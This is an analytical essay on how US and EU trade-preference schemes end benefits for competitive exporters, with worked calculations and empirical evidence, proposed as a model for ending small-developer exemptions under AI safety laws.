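# Graduation clauses in trade preferences as a model for ending AI safety exemptions

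## What graduation means in trade, and what AI exemptions are

In trade policy, a country graduates when it loses a tariff benefit because it has become too rich or too competitive to need it. Since the 1970s, richer countries have charged lower tariffs, or none, on many goods from developing countries, and they withdraw the benefit once an exporter meets some test. Several laws on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) now similarly exempt smaller developers from some or all of the duties they place on companies that build the most powerful systems. Trade officials have argued for half a century about when tariff preferences should end, but the debate about when AI exemptions should end has barely begun, and nobody seems to have proposed in print that they end in the same way.

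### Equal tariffs, and the exception for poorer countries

A tariff is a tax on imported goods. The importer pays it at the border, usually as a percentage of the goods' value, and the exporter loses sales or makes less profit. Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) are not free to set a different rate for each country. Article I of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the 1947 treaty from which the WTO grew, contains the most-favoured-nation rule. Each member must give the products of every other member treatment "no less favourable than that accorded to the products of any other country", in the words of a 1996 WTO publication. A government that cuts its tariff on one member's bicycles to 5% must therefore charge 5% on bicycles from all members. Despite its name, the rule gives no country special favour, and US law now uses the term "normal trade relations".

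Small countries gain from the rule because they receive concessions that only large countries have the bargaining power to negotiate. Developing countries nonetheless objected to it early on. They argued that treating unequal partners equally was unfair, and that the universal rule the industrialised countries insisted on left them competing on the same terms as established manufacturers. *Generalized System of Preferences (GSP)* (2022), a report by the US Congressional Research Service, traces tariff preferences to an attempt to reconcile the two positions.

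The compromise came on 26 March 1968 in New Delhi, at the second meeting of the United Nations Conference on Trade and Development (UNCTAD). Delegates agreed to the early creation of a system of "generalized, non-reciprocal and non-discriminatory preferences", according to the resolution as quoted by the trade scholars Hoekman and Mavroidis. "Generalized" meant open to developing countries at large, whereas older preferences had often followed colonial ties. "Non-reciprocal" meant that the beneficiaries owed no tariff cuts in return. The resolution aimed to raise export earnings, promote industrialisation and speed up growth, three aims that Madagascar's delegate read into the record of the UN General Assembly's *1811th Plenary Meeting* (1969).

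On its face, a preference for some countries breaches Article I. GATT members first dealt with this in 1971 by waiving the article for ten years. They later replaced the waiver with a permanent permission, GATT's *Differential and More Favourable Treatment Reciprocity and Fuller Participation of Developing Countries* (1979), which trade lawyers call the Enabling Clause. Its first paragraph lets members give developing countries better terms "notwithstanding" Article I, without extending those terms to anyone else.

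### What the preference is worth to an exporter

The Generalised System of Preferences (GSP) that grew out of the New Delhi conference is a set of national schemes, because the richer countries could not agree on a single list of goods. Each government chooses which countries benefit, which products qualify and how much to cut tariffs.

Travel bags made of man-made fibre show how the American version worked. The ordinary US tariff on them is 17.6%, but under the GSP it was zero, so the duty on a $100,000 shipment was $17,600 lower if it came from a beneficiary country. The exporter could keep some of that difference or use it to win buyers with a lower price. To qualify, the bags had to come directly from the beneficiary country, and at least 35% of their value had to originate there. Congress had long excluded luggage to protect American producers. The Congressional Research Service found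 that imports of travel goods under the scheme rose substantially after Congress changed the law in 2015 and the President opened the category to all beneficiaries in 2017.

European preferences are often smaller. Under the European Union's regulation *applying a generalised scheme of tariff preferences* (2026), which updates a scheme dating from 1971, the standard arrangement suspends duties entirely on "non-sensitive" products. On sensitive products, which compete with those of European producers, it generally takes 3.5 percentage points off the ordinary rate, so a 10% duty becomes 6.5%. For textiles, it cuts the duty by a fifth, so 10% becomes 8%.

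### Why the benefit was meant to be temporary

The founders of the system expected it to end once it had served its purpose. The 1971 waiver ran for ten years, and a later UN resolution, reproduced by UN Documents, urged governments not to end the scheme after the "ten years originally envisaged". The Enabling Clause removed the time limit on the permission to discriminate, but it kept the idea that a country's claim to special terms would fade. In its seventh paragraph, developing countries accept that their capacity to make concessions should improve as their economies grow, and that they would then "expect to participate more fully" in GATT's ordinary rights and obligations. The paragraph sets no income level, date or procedure for deciding that a country has reached that point, so governments that grant preferences had to set their own.

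One argument for taking the benefit back is that a successful exporter can manage without it. EU legislators argue in the preamble to their regulation that countries the World Bank classes as upper-middle-income or high-income are rich enough to diversify their exports without help.

They add that continued preferences for such countries would "increase the competitive pressure on exports from poorer, more vulnerable countries". A preference for one country can hurt other beneficiaries that sell the same goods. Suppose a middle-income country with large bag factories and a poor country with one workshop both sell to the United States duty-free. The workshop has a 17.6% advantage over producers outside the scheme but none over the factories, which are its real competitors. If the middle-income country graduates, its bags become subject to the full tariff and the workshop gains an advantage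 over the factories. Whether buyers then turn to the workshop or to a bigger factory in a country that never had the preference is an empirical question.

There were doubts from the start about who would gain from the system. At the 1969 meeting of the UN General Assembly, Cameroon's delegate said that preferences on manufactures would hardly help a country like his, which had few manufactures to sell. Cameroon had a stake in the matter, since it already had privileged access to the European Economic Community, the EU's forerunner, and wanted to protect it. But his point still holds, because a tariff cut is worth most to countries that already have factories.

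Graduation is meant to protect domestic industry as well as to help poor exporters. The EU regulation aims both to reduce poverty and to avoid harming European industry, and the Congressional Research Service lists protection for import-sensitive industries among the usual conditions of these schemes. Removing a strong exporter's preference helps the domestic producers who compete with it, whether or not it helps the poorer countries that legislators may cite to defend the rule.

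### Four ways a benefit can end

A benefit of this kind can end on a fixed date, when a number crosses a threshold, when an official decides to end it, or when the holder gives it up. Real schemes combine these methods, but the methods differ in who has to act and in what happens if nobody does.

A fixed end date, or sunset, applies to every holder at once, however their circumstances have changed. Congress authorised the American GSP in 1974 and let it lapse on 31 December 2020. *Retooling U.S. Trade to Meet the China Challenge*, a paper from the think tank CSIS, counts 14 renewals in between. India and Turkey had already lost their preferences by then, but the lapse also ended preferences for far poorer countries. The programme was still expired in August 2026 (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

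Legislators can also move an expiry date. The African Growth and Opportunity Act, a separate US scheme for sub-Saharan Africa, lapsed on 30 September 2025. Congress revived it retroactively in February 2026, with a new expiry in December 2026. In September 2026 a government funding law extended it again, to the end of 2028, according to Law360's *US Extends Trade Programs With African Countries, Haiti*. An end date with that history is little help to a bag maker deciding whether to build a second factory. The EU has chosen a ten-year term for its main scheme and no expiry for the least-developed countries, a UN-designated group of very poor countries.

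A numerical test ends the benefit for one holder while the rest keep it. US law ends trade preferences for any country that counts as high-income in World Bank statistics. In 2015 President Obama determined that Seychelles, Uruguay and Venezuela met that test, and they lost their eligibility at the start of 2017. Other tests use trade instead of income. The US competitive need limitation applies to a country's exports of a single product, and the EU's section graduation applies to its exports of a whole group of products. With a numerical test, nobody has to decide whether Uruguay still deserves help, but the number may be out of date or may measure the wrong thing. Venezuela, for example, graduated as a high-income country when its economy was already collapsing.

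Officials can also end preferences without a numerical test. The President may end a country's preferences on finding that it is sufficiently competitive or developed, and President Trump removed Turkey on that ground in May 2019. Two weeks later he removed India, after three American industry associations had complained about access to its market. Only Turkey's removal was graduation in the proper sense, because India lost its benefits over its conduct, as Cambodia lost some of its European preferences over human rights. Discretion lets officials weigh circumstances that a formula would miss, but it also lets them act for unrelated reasons or delay for years. Where the law allows, they can also grant a waiver, which lets a benefit continue even though its holder has met the numerical test for ending it.

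The holder's own choice matters most in the WTO, where members generally decide for themselves whether they are developing countries. Those that claim the status can draw on special and differential treatment, meaning lighter or later obligations under WTO agreements. No outside test ends that claim, so a country with nothing to gain from giving up the status has little reason to do so. Under GSP schemes, the government granting the preference chooses the beneficiaries, but a country can still give up its preference in exchange for other terms. Colombia and Panama accepted obligations of their own in return for new terms under free trade agreements with the United States, and the laws that put those agreements into effect ended their GSP status.

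### AI safety duties, and the developers that escape them

In AI, the burden is a set of duties, and the benefit is exemption from them. The duties concern a particular kind of system. A foundation model is an AI model that takes large amounts of data and computing power to build and can then serve many purposes, from writing software to answering medical questions. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested after vetoing an earlier safety bill, uses "frontier models" to mean the most capable foundation models of their time. Its examples from March 2025 included OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which newer models have since overtaken. "Frontier" is thus a relative term, like "competitive" in trade, because a model can drop out of the category without changing.

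Because capability is hard to define in a statute, some laws use training compute instead. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). For a conventional language model, a common rule of thumb estimates it by multiplying the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) by the number of tokens (the word fragments it learns from), and then by six. A model with one trillion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text would need about 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. That is just below the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold in California's law, under which the heaviest duties also depend on the developer's revenue.

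The duties may require a developer to publish a safety framework, a document explaining how it will look for severe risks in its models and what it will do if it finds them. The developer may also have to report incidents to a public authority, such as a model giving someone real help with a cyberattack. Some proposals also call for yearly audits by a third party, or for testing, in which the developer or an outside evaluator tries to find out what dangerous things a model can do. Bommasani and colleagues favour publication, outside evaluation and incident reporting because the public and legislators otherwise know little about what developers are doing.

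The usual reason for exempting small developers is that much of the cost of compliance is fixed. Companies of any size have to write the framework, keep it current, run the reporting system and pay the lawyers. If compliance costs $1 million a year, a developer with $10 million in revenue would spend 10% of it on compliance, while one with $10 billion would spend 0.01%. Identical requirements would then favour large companies and might keep new ones from starting. The European Union applies a limited version of this reasoning in customs law when it waives GSP duties of 1% or less, since collecting them may cost more than they bring in.

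The argument applies to some duties more than others. Writing a framework is close to a pure fixed cost, whereas testing costs more for a developer that releases more models. The argument is also based only on what a company can afford, so a small company with a dangerous model has the same claim to relief on grounds of cost as one with a harmless model.

The argument is also temporary, as the case for tariff preferences was. A company that could not afford a compliance team in its first year may have hundreds of millions of dollars and a model that rivals the best by its fourth. Bommasani and colleagues call thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools" and advise legislators to provide for changing them, including by replacing the measure itself when it stops tracking what matters. That leaves open what should happen to a particular developer that has outgrown its exemption. The exemption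 could lapse on a set date, end when revenue, compute or capability passes a threshold, continue until a regulator withdraws it, or last as long as the company describes itself as small. When should such an exemption end, and what happens if it never does?

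## How trade law decides that an exporter has become competitive

For most exporters, officials use customs statistics to add up what the country sold, and withdraw the preference if the total exceeds a threshold set in law. The United States and the European Union differ on most other details, including what to count, how finely to divide the products, how many years to consider and whether an exporter can regain the preference. Both assess the country as a whole. Customs statistics combine the sales of every firm that ships a product, so a new workshop loses its preference on the same day as the factory whose sales took the country over the threshold.

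### The American test: one product in one year

The US competitive need limitation (CNL) applies to one product from one country. A product here normally means a single eight-digit line of the US tariff schedule, and these lines are narrow. Man-made-fibre travel bags, with their 17.6% duty, have a different line from leather ones. Call M the value of US imports of the product from the country in a calendar year, and W the value of US imports of the same product from the whole world. Duty-free treatment ends if

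M > C, or M ÷ W ≥ 50%,

where C is a dollar ceiling that rises each year:

C = $75 million + $5 million × (year − 1996).

By 2020, the last year before the American scheme lapsed, the ceiling had reached $195 million.

The statute, as reproduced in OpenJurist's *19 USC 2463*, removes a country's preference for a product if its exports are "in excess of" a dollar ceiling or make up at least half of all imports of that product. A country exactly at the ceiling therefore keeps its preference, provided its share of imports is below half. Indirect exports count too, so an exporter cannot avoid the limits by sending its goods through a third country.

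If an exporter exceeds either limit for a product in a single year, the President must end the preference for that product unless he grants a waiver. The OpenJurist copy gives a deadline of 1 July in the following year, but Congress moved it to 1 November when it renewed the programme in 2018, giving importers ten months after the end of the year instead of six.

The two triggers catch different exporters. In 2020, according to the Congressional Research Service, $16.9 billion of goods entered duty-free under a scheme that covered more than 3,500 products. That averages less than $5 million per product across all beneficiaries, so a ceiling of $195 million catches only exporters with exceptionally large sales. The 50% rule matters in small markets. If a country sells the US $2.1 million of a product and total US imports of it are $4 million, the country's 52.5% share exceeds the limit, even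 though its sales are about a hundredth of the dollar ceiling.

The ceiling has also tightened without a vote in Congress. The annual $5 million increase was 6.7% of the ceiling in 1996 but 2.6% in 2020, so a country whose sales only kept pace with a fast-growing American market would move closer to the limit. H.R. 6171, a bill that did not become law, would have raised the ceiling by 6.5% a year, close to its original pace.

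Least-developed countries and beneficiaries of the African Growth and Opportunity Act are exempt from both triggers, so they owe no duty even if they supply all American imports of a product. In 2022, 44 of the scheme's 119 beneficiaries were least-developed countries. The African programme extends the exemption to others, such as Ghana and Kenya, that are too well off to be classed as least developed.

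US law allows, but does not require, the President to restore duty-free treatment lost in this way if the country's exports of the product were within both limits in the preceding calendar year.

### The European test: a group of products over three years

The European Union sorts goods into much broader groups, watches them for longer and ignores absolute values. Its rules are in the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1395* (2026), which replaces a 2012 regulation and applies from 1 January 2027 to the end of 2036. The regulation divides the tariff into sections of one or more chapters, such as S-8b, which covers travel bags, handbags, other leather goods and furs.

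For each section and each country, the Commission calculates

share = average yearly EU imports from the country ÷ average yearly EU imports from all beneficiaries,

with both averages taken over the same three consecutive years. Preferences for the whole section stop if the share exceeds a threshold. The general threshold is 47%, down from 57% under the old regulation. For textiles and clothing it is 37%. A much lower figure, 17.5%, applies to three sections: live plants and cut flowers, animal and vegetable oils, and mineral products.

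The denominator of the European figure leaves out imports from countries outside the scheme, such as China, so a country can have 47% of the beneficiaries' trade and a tiny part of the European market. Suppose the EU imports €1 billion of a section's goods from beneficiaries and €12 billion from all countries. A beneficiary that sells €480 million of them has 48% of the beneficiaries' trade and loses its preference, though it supplies only 4% of all imports. The American 50% trigger is a share of all imports, so it comes closer to measuring market dominance. The European figure measures how far one beneficiary outweighs the others, which suits the stated aim of relieving pressure on poorer exporters better than it suits a test of competitiveness.

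The regulation's preamble and binding text differ slightly on how the criteria apply over three years. In the preamble, the European Parliament and Council describe a section that meets the criteria "over three consecutive years", and say they want to eliminate the effect of "large and exceptional variations in the import statistics". Article 8 instead uses a three-year average, which reduces the effect of an exceptional year but does not eliminate it. For example, a country whose shares are 40%, 40% and 64% in three years of equal total trade has an average of 48%, so it loses the preference even though it passed 47% only once.

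Only countries on the standard arrangement can lose a section in this way. The least-developed countries are exempt, as are members of GSP+, a more generous arrangement for vulnerable economies that ratify and carry out listed international conventions. *The new EU Generalised Scheme of Preferences*, a factsheet from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), counts 65 beneficiaries under the new regulation: 46 least-developed countries, eight in GSP+ and 11 on the standard arrangement.

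The exempt countries' exports still count in the total used to calculate each country's share. By the factsheet's estimate, the least-developed countries account for about 51% of trade under the scheme. In clothing, for example, Bangladesh, which has the least-developed countries' terms, sells the EU several times as much as India does, and this holds down India's share. India still has preferences on clothing, although it has had none on textiles since at least 2023.

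### Who is on the European list

The Commission reviews the suspended sections every three years, after consulting a committee of member states, and can restore preferences as well as remove them. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1909* (2025) contains the list in force during 2026, which the Commission drew up under the old thresholds. The list covers twelve of India's sections, including chemicals, plastics, textiles, steel, machinery and vehicles. Indonesia has four: animal products, oils and fats, minerals, and wood. Kenya has one, live plants and flowers, which is among the three sections with the 17.5% threshold.

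Indian leather goods were on the earlier list, according to the European Commission's *Suspension for the year 2023 of certain tariff preferences*, but are not on the list for 2026. India's share of the whole section, which includes travel bags, had fallen to the threshold or below, so Indian bag makers regained the European preference in January 2026. The share could have fallen because Indian firms sold less or because firms in other beneficiary countries sold more.

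The 2026 list was to run until the end of 2028, but the new regulation requires a fresh one from 1 January 2027. Indonesia and Kenya both leave the scheme on that date, so India is the only country on the 2026 list that could appear on the new one. India's list of suspended sections seems more likely to grow than shrink, because the threshold falls from 57% of the trade to 47%. Sections in which India had more than 57% stay suspended unless its share has since dropped by more than ten percentage points. Sections between the two figures now qualify for suspension as well, though newer trade data could put some of them below 47%.

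The Commission's statistics are old by the time its list takes effect. For the 2026 list, it used imports from 2021 to 2023, as recorded in its database on 1 September 2024. A country whose exports surged in 2024 would have stayed off that list and, on the old timetable, could have kept its preference until 2029. Under the American rule, the same surge would have ended the preference by November 2025 if the American scheme had been in force.

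### Income lines and periods of notice

Both systems also remove whole countries that have become rich enough, whatever they export. The United States uses the World Bank's high-income line, which was about $14,000 of national income per head in the mid-2025 classification. The European Union uses the World Bank's upper-middle-income line, which was about $4,500.

The difference affects how much each scheme relies on its product test. Brazil and Thailand were large beneficiaries of the American scheme when it lapsed, but neither receives European preferences. Because the United States kept such middle-income countries in its scheme, it needed a way to withdraw preferences from their strongest products. The European Union removes these countries altogether, so its section test affects only a few countries that have low incomes per head but large industries, above all India.

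The American statute, published on govinfo, requires the President to remove a country once he determines that it is high-income. Removal takes effect on 1 January of the second year after the determination, so the three countries found to be high-income in 2015 kept their preferences through 2016. The law also requires 60 days' notice to Congress and the country before any removal. According to a note in the code, the President delegated the task of notifying the country to the US Trade Representative in 1996.

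Under the European rule, a country ceases to qualify once it has been classified as upper-middle income or above for three consecutive years. It is removed on 1 January of the second calendar year after the year in which it ceased to qualify. A country that receives its third consecutive classification in July 2029 would therefore leave on 1 January 2031, with about 18 months' warning.

In an act published on EUR-Lex, the Commission notes that the World Bank classed Indonesia as upper-middle-income in 2023, 2024 and 2025, and ends its trade preferences from 1 January 2027. The old regulation required one year's notice from the date the decision took effect, but the new rule would have led to the same end date. The World Bank had also moved Indonesia up in 2020, but it moved the country back down in 2021 after the pandemic had cut incomes, so the three-year count restarted and Indonesia kept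 its preferences.

The requirement favours the country, because it loses the preference only after three consecutive years above the income threshold, and a single year below restarts the count. A removed country that fell back to lower-middle income would again meet the condition for standard preferences, and the Commission reviews the list of beneficiaries every year.

A country can also lose its preferences through a trade agreement, which brings the longest notice. If an agreement with the EU gives a country terms at least as good as the GSP on substantially all trade, its standard preferences end on 1 January of the third calendar year after the year in which the agreement starts to apply. Exporters therefore have between two and three years to learn the new paperwork and rules of origin. Kenya is losing its preferences this way under the earlier regulation, because of an agreement in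 effect since July 2024, as Cristina Isidoro Maroto of the customs-software company WiseTech explains. India may follow. India and the EU aim to bring their agreement into force in 2027, according to EUbusiness' *EU-India Free Trade Agreement set for 2027 entry into force* (2026). If they do, and the agreement meets the condition, India's standard preferences would end on 1 January 2030.

Countries that leave the least-developed category also get a transition period, and then move down one level of trade preferences instead of losing them all. São Tomé and Príncipe keeps its duty-free access until the end of 2028 and moves to the standard arrangement the next day.

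Exporters who lose preferences for a product section get the shortest notice. The Commission's decision takes effect on the 1 January after the act enters into force, however late in the year that is. The Commission adopted the 2026 list on 24 September 2025, which left about 14 weeks. A bag maker with a contract for spring delivery would already have agreed its price. But the regulation also requires the Commission to keep the relevant import data in a public database, so an exporters' association that follows the figures can work out its country's share well before the decision.

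### One exporter under both tests

Tavara, an invented lower-middle-income country, exports travel bags to both markets. It is not a least-developed country, belongs to neither the African programme nor GSP+, and has no trade agreement with the EU.

In 2017 Tavara sells $176 million of man-made-fibre bags to the United States, below that year's ceiling of $180 million ($75 million + $5 million × 21). Total US imports of the product are $1.5 billion, so Tavara's share is just under 12%. Tavara passes both parts of the test, and its bags stay duty-free.

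In 2018 Tavara's sales grow by 6%, to $187 million, while the ceiling rises by less than 3%, to $185 million. Exceeding the ceiling is enough to trigger the loss of duty-free treatment, even though Tavara's share of US imports is still only about 12%. Without a waiver, the bags lose that treatment by 1 November 2019. At 17.6%, the duty on a year's sales of $187 million would be about $33 million.

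Because the ceiling rises each year, a country can lose its preference and become eligible to regain it without any change in its sales. If Tavara sells exactly $187 million again in 2019, it will be below that year's ceiling of $190 million, and the President could restore the preference in 2020.

In Europe the calculation covers all of section S-8b, so Tavara's travel bags are counted together with its handbags, other leather goods and furs. Suppose Tavara sells €420 million of these goods every year for three years. Another standard beneficiary, Belmar, sells €300 million a year, and all the other beneficiaries together sell €280 million. Tavara's share of the €1 billion total is 42%, which is below both the new threshold of 47% and the old one of 57%, so it keeps its preference.

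Tavara thus counts as too competitive in the United States, where it supplies an eighth of imported bags, but not in the European scheme, where it supplies more than two-fifths of what beneficiaries sell. Conversely, if it sold only €6 million of the section's goods to Europe and the other beneficiaries together sold €4 million, its share would be 60% and it would lose the European preference, even though its sales would be far below an American dollar ceiling.

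### When another country leaves the scheme

A share can rise because the country sells more or because the total shrinks. Suppose Belmar signs a trade agreement with the EU and leaves the GSP. European shops go on buying the same bags from the same factories, but Belmar's €300 million drops out of the denominator:

before: €420 million ÷ €1,000 million = 42%

after: €420 million ÷ €700 million = 60%.

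Tavara is now over the threshold without having sold any more bags, and it loses its preference just as Belmar, its largest rival, secures permanent terms that are at least as good. The rule was meant to shift advantage away from the strongest exporter, but here it has benefited Belmar, a strong exporter that negotiated.

The timing depends on why the other country left. Under Article 8(4), the Commission must disregard imports from a country that will have lost its GSP preferences because of a trade agreement by the day the new list takes effect. The article has no such exclusion for a country that leaves because of its income. In that case the calculation uses the countries that were beneficiaries on 1 September of the review year, so the departing country's trade may stay in the denominator for one more list. Indonesia's treatment in the list due in January 2027 is open to argument, because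 on 1 September 2026 it was still receiving preferences under the old regulation, but the new regulation's annex no longer shows it as a beneficiary.

Real departures have been larger than Belmar's. Vietnam left the EU scheme at the start of 2023 after concluding a trade agreement, which removed its trade from the calculations that determine India's suspensions. The Free Press Journal's *EU GSP Suspension Impacts Only 2.66% Of India's Exports To Bloc* reports that India's commerce ministry attributes the country's graduation to "the increasing competitiveness of its exports". That is probably part of the explanation, but Vietnam's departure would have raised India's share even if Indian sales had stayed flat.

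Article 8(6) provides a remedy. When a country leaves because of its income or a trade agreement, the Commission may change the thresholds "so as to maintain proportionally the same weight" of the suspended sections. The regulation gives no formula. The natural one follows from the arithmetic above. Let D be the old total, B the trade of the country that left, and T the old threshold. Every remaining country's share grows by the factor D ÷ (D − B), so the new threshold should grow by the same factor:

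new threshold = T × D ÷ (D − B).

With Belmar gone, the factor is 1,000 ÷ 700, or about 1.43, and the threshold rises from 47% to 67%. Tavara, at 60%, is below that and keeps its preference. Belmar's departure doesn't change which of the remaining countries are over the threshold.

The Commission seems to have reasoned similarly when China left the scheme in 2015. It raised the general threshold from 17.5% to 57%, and the one for textiles and clothing from 14.5% to 47.2%. Both rose by a factor of nearly 3.26, which would be the right adjustment if the departing countries had supplied 69% of the trade. Three sections still have the old general threshold of 17.5%, presumably because the departing countries had sold little in them. The thresholds did not change when Vietnam left.

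The remedy has several weaknesses as protection for an exporter like Tavara. The Commission has the power to adjust but no duty to, and either the Parliament or the Council can block an adjustment by objecting within two months, which they can extend to four. A common threshold also cannot suit every section. If Belmar supplied 30% of the beneficiaries' bags and none of their ceramics, raising the general threshold to 67% would be right for bags but would let a country with 60% of the ceramics trade keep a preference it should have lost. The formula also fails when the departing country was dominant. Once B is more than 53% of D, a threshold of 47% scales up to more than 100%, so no country could ever graduate from the section.

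If India's trade agreement takes effect in 2027 as planned, India will leave the scheme in 2030, on the same day that the next list of suspended sections is due to apply. Its trade will immediately drop out of the denominator used to calculate other countries' shares. Pakistan could be among the countries affected, because its GSP+ terms, which exempt it from section graduation, last only until the end of 2028 unless it reapplies under the new rules. If it failed to requalify, its textiles would face the 37% threshold in a scheme without India.

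### What follows from each choice

The table sets out the main tests side by side.

| | US product limit | EU section graduation | US income rule | EU income rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measure | Dollar value, or share of all US imports of the product | Share of EU imports from beneficiaries | High-income class | Upper-middle-income class or above |
| Period | One calendar year | Average of three years | One determination by the President | Three years in a row |
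| What ends | Preference for one product | Preference for a whole section | All GSP preferences | All standard preferences |
| When it ends | By 1 November of the next year | 1 January after the act enters into force | 1 January of the second year after the determination | 1 January of the second year after the country ceases to qualify |
| Way back | President may restore it | Three-yearly review, if the share has fallen | New designation by the President | One year below the line breaks the run |

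An exporter can check an absolute ceiling against its own country's sales, and nothing that happens in Belmar can put Tavara over $185 million. But the ceiling must be updated constantly as prices and markets grow, and the same sum can be most of one market and a small part of another. A relative measure adjusts for inflation automatically and reflects the size of the market, but it makes each exporter's position depend on who else is in the comparison. The American share, which is measured against all imports, is the better of the two shares for testing competitiveness because it does not jump when a trading partner changes legal status.

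A one-year measure detects changes in trade sooner than a three-year average, but short-term fluctuations affect it more. One large order in December can make a country lose its American preference, and a firm that expects the limit to be reached can hold a shipment back until January. A three-year average makes both less likely, but it also lets a country that has become highly competitive keep its preference for years. In the European system, the three-yearly review and the age of the data contribute more to this delay than the average does. The Commission could keep the average and recalculate it every year, just as it will review the list of beneficiary countries every year.

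With narrow categories, the successful product loses its preference and the others keep theirs. Under the American rule, Tavara's leather wallets stay duty-free when its fibre bags graduate. The European sections are broader. Section S-16 runs from nuclear reactors to microwave ovens, so Indian makers of kitchen appliances lose their preference along with makers of industrial pumps, whichever group accounts for the country's share. According to its preamble, the European regulation uses sections and sub-sections to reduce the number of cases in which unlike products graduate together. Finer categories would require more calculations and give exporters more chances to avoid the limit by redesigning a product to fall under a different tariff line. Income rules are the broadest, and they do not measure competitiveness, because a country can grow rich on oil without having any factory that could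 compete under the full tariff.

The European review uses the same threshold to remove and restore preferences, so a country whose share hovers around 47% could lose and regain preferences for a section every three years. Its exporters would find that hard to plan around. The American President can refuse to restore a preference, which avoids this repeated switching but means that an exporter whose competitiveness has declined may never regain it.

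All these product tests remove the whole preference at once. The European regulation is gentler on rice. It compares imports from a country with their ten-year average. If they exceed the permitted level, a quota equal to a year's volume still enters on preferential terms, and the ordinary duty applies only to the excess. If the American rule had worked this way, Tavara would have paid 17.6% on the $2 million above its ceiling, or $352,000, instead of $33 million.

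Tavara reached $187 million while its bags entered duty-free and many of its rivals paid 17.6%. The law treats the customs figures as evidence of what Tavara can sell without the preference, even though they record sales made with it. Using a different period or denominator would not solve this problem.

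## What happened to exporters that lost their preferences

Sales after a preference ends show whether an exporter can compete without it. *Export Competitiveness of Developing Countries and US Trade Policy* (Hakobyan, 2017) examined 202 cases between 1997 and 2009 in which a country lost duty-free treatment for a product under the US competitive need limitation. The US Trade Representative calls such exporters "super competitive". If that is accurate, they should have kept selling at the ordinary tariff.

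After a country lost its US trade preference for a product, US imports of that product from the country fell by an average of about 75% by the third year of exclusion. The country's share of all US imports of the product dropped by 42 percentage points, from an average of 63%. The decline was abrupt in the first year and continued in the next two. These figures come from 202 cases, which covered $6.9 billion of trade in the year before exclusion, about 31% of an average year's imports under the preference scheme.

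Hakobyan's regressions estimate how far each case's imports in the first, second and third years of exclusion differed from its imports beforehand. They control for the exporting country's size and stage of development, the number of countries that export the product, and several other features. Earlier studies of these exclusions had relied on descriptive statistics.

### Large exporters and small ones

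The average combines two different outcomes. In a summary of her study, Hakobyan reports that exclusion had a negligible effect on the largest exporters, whose sales had exceeded the dollar ceiling. The losses came mainly from exporters that had reached the 50% share despite low sales.

Indian gold necklaces and Argentine green olives both lost their preference in 2008, for different reasons. India sold the United States $266 million of gold necklaces and neck chains in 2007, more than twice that year's ceiling of $130 million. Argentina supplied 66% of American green olive imports that year, after selling none in the previous five. An industry that sells $266 million of jewellery in a year is plausibly large enough to cope with a tariff. A single year of olive shipments is much weaker evidence that an industry can cope, since it could reflect one large contract or a bad harvest elsewhere.

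Cases like the olives were far more common. Ornelas (2016), in *Special and Differential Treatment for Developing Countries*, a survey of the research, notes that the share test triggered 86% of the exclusions Hakobyan studied. In three-quarters of those, total American imports of the product were small enough to make the country eligible for a waiver, but it did not get one. In 2017 the waiver was available for products with total imports of up to $23.5 million. A country supplying half of that would have sold less than $12 million, about a fifteenth of that year's dollar ceiling.

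The tariff may not account for the whole 75%. The rule picks out exporters in what may be an unusually good year, after which sales often fall anyway. Ornelas reports that the estimated losses were smaller, though still substantial, when Hakobyan also compared the excluded products with other dutiable goods from the same countries and with the same products from other countries. An earlier estimate of hers, cited in Blanchard and Hakobyan (2013), in *The U.S. Generalized System of Preferences*, was a 60% fall after three years.

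However, the losses were larger for products with higher tariffs, which would not be expected if sales were merely returning to normal after one good year. To the extent that sales were returning to normal, the exporter had never been as strong as that year suggested, so the test still gave the wrong result.

### The auditors' 57 cases

The US General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, had doubted the test long before. Its *Assessment of the Generalized System of Preferences Program* (1994) covers 57 exclusions that took effect in 1990 and 1991, many of them for Mexican products. By July 1992, the affected country had lost market share in 37 cases, with losses ranging from a few percentage points to its entire share. In the other 20, it had kept or increased its share.

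GAO called these results "only indicative" because it had only one or two years of data after each exclusion and had not accounted for other events that might have affected the market. It also found that the amount of duty-free trade before an exclusion did not predict the effect, which is hard to reconcile with Hakobyan's contrast between large and small exporters. Hakobyan's result deserves more weight because she had more than three times as many cases, followed them for longer and controlled for differences between countries and products.

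Few exporters stopped selling to the United States entirely. GAO counted 245 country-product combinations that were excluded on competitiveness grounds at the end of 1992, and the United States was still importing 225 of them. That alone does not show that the test was sound, since a country can still ship a few containers a year of a product it used to dominate.

A representative of Brazil's copper-zinc rod industry told GAO that it had lost its preference in 1991 even though its exports to the United States had hardly changed. Other countries had sold less, so Brazil's share of the total had passed the limit. An exporter can therefore fail the American share test because its competitors' sales fall.

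GAO's figures on readmission also suggest that many products stayed excluded after they had stopped being competitive. Until 1989, American policy was not to restore preferences to products from the more advanced beneficiaries, even after exports had fallen back within the limits. Once officials relaxed that policy, Mexico regained preferences for 209 of its 285 excluded products, and Brazil for 90 of its 132. Only products back within the limits could qualify, so in about seven in ten of these exclusions the exporter no longer met the law's definition of competitive. Some products may have qualified only because the dollar ceiling had risen.

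Hong Kong, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan did much better. The United States removed all four from the scheme at the start of 1989, when they were supplying more than half of its duty-free imports. Their sales to the United States of the kinds of goods the scheme covered fell only slightly, from $29.0 billion in 1988 to $28.1 billion in 1992. Their share of American imports of those goods fell from 18.8% to 13.3% because the market grew by more than a third, but it had already been falling before they were removed. Only about a third of the goods they sold in 1988 had entered duty-free under the scheme, so they also had less to lose.

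### Evidence from Europe

Exporters that lost their EU preferences also lost sales. *The Trade Impact of Surprise Graduations from the EU’s GSP scheme* examines products that lost their preferences in the EU's 2014 reform when exporters could not realistically have foreseen it. The surprise makes the comparison cleaner, because firms that expect a tariff may ship goods early, which exaggerates the later drop. After three years, the value of the affected trade had fallen by nearly 35% on average, including falls of 24% for India and 67% for Nigeria.

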